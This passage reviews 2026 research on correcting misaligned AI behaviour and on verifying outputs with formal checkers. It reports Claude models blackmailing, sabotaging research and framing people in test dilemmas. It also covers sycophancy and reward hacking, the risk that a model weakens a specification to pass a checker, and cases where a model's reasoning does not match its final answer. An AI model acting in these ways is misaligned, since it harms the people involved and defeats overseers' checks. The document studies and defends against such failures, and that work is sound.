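In fictional dilemmas, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime to reach a goal. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fixes for this behavior. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 did these things after different kinds of training.

| Training data | Size | Misaligned behaviour |
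|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good actions and ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The test alone can't distinguish the last two methods, but an automated audit with other scenarios did. In that audit, training on dilemmas similar to the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour, while the model trained on giving advice did best overall. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much. The advice data resembled the test far less, so that model's good test result is better evidence of a general change in behaviour.

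The quality of the advice mattered. An AI model had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for Claude, and without this step the rate rose from about 1% to 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about those principles and on stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why these methods work and cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they did not test.

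In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) automated a cycle that closely resembles verify-fix-verify. Their agent starts from one example of bad behaviour, a kind of counterexample, and proposes hypotheses about which other prompts cause it. It generates prompts for each hypothesis and retrains the model on some of them. It uses a second set of prompts to choose the training settings and a third, based on different hypotheses, for the final test.

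A3 made a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters less sycophantic, meaning less willing to accept a user's false correction. The failure rate was 5.3% on A3's own final test, but on an outside benchmark it fell only from 68% to 42%. The prompts the agent generated evidently did not cover everything the benchmark measures. The Qwen model's scores on general knowledge and science barely changed, but retraining a Llama model with the settings chosen by hand for Qwen lowered one such score from 46% to 12%.

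Chen, Wen and Kirchner guarded against narrow fixes in a larger study. Their agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten failures in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, including deception, sycophancy and obedience to hidden instructions. For each failure, the agents tried to improve three to five benchmarks at once, without ever seeing the test examples. Their score was the geometric mean of the improvements, so a fix that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. A separate check rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

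The best methods closed from 26% (sycophancy) to 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. On a benchmark hidden from the agents, the top method improved on the original model for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and almost always helped in simulated conversations designed to provoke the failure. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize.

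These results are encouraging, but closing 26% of a gap leaves most of the failure in place. The study also covers only failures that already have good benchmarks. Chen, Wen and Kirchner point out that an agent has nothing to optimize against if a failure is new or very rare.

### Checking each output instead

A system can also leave the model unverified and release only outputs that pass a sound checker. Every released output then satisfies the checked rule, regardless of the model's size or training. This works like the shield around a controller, and it suits computer code and plans, for which people can write precise rules.

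In *VeruSteer*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study systems in which a language model writes proofs for programs in the Rust language. A checker called Verus reports errors in each attempt, and the model revises the program until Verus accepts it or a limit on rounds is reached. For one program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, Verus reports that the sum may become too large for the computer's number format, and that a statement meant to hold after every step of the loop may fail. Repairing the size problem first did not succeed in five rounds. Repairing the loop statement first did, because that statement also helps to prove that the sum stays small enough.

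VeruSteer learns which error to repair first. In a replay of 1,270 recorded repair problems, this raised the number of verified programs from 185 to 194, about 15% of the total. With a success rate this low, the system often has nothing to release, though the programs it accepts are no less reliable. A rejected program may be correct and lack only the annotations that Verus needs for the proof. The system must also prevent the model from changing the specification, or the model could get a program accepted by weakening it.

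Such proofs can cover widely used software. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, October 2026) reports that Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

Accepted outputs can also serve as training data. *Governance Records as Supervision* (Salas, 2026) demonstrates this with plans for rearranging blocks. When a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters reasoned at length about 32 problems, an independent checker accepted its plans for 24 of them. Salas then trained the same model on these 24 plans to answer without long reasoning. On 80 new problems, the number of accepted plans rose from 1 to 57. Eight repetitions of the training gave between 45 and 70 accepted plans. However, training on plans the checker selected was not reliably better than training on plans the model selected itself. The retrained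 model still failed on many problems, so the system has to keep checking every plan.

As Salas notes, the checker defines correctness only within its stated rules, so a program can provably avoid memory errors and still do something its user never wanted. No such checker exists for medical advice, summaries or most conversation. For agents that send messages or delete files, each action has to be checked before it is taken, and even then a series of permitted actions can cause harm together.

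Reading a model's reasoning does not replace checking its answer. Wadhwa and colleagues studied two models that write out their reasoning before answering. They looked at cases where the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check. In 22% of these cases for one model and 49% for the other, BEAVER proved that the final answer had more than a 10% chance of failing the same check.
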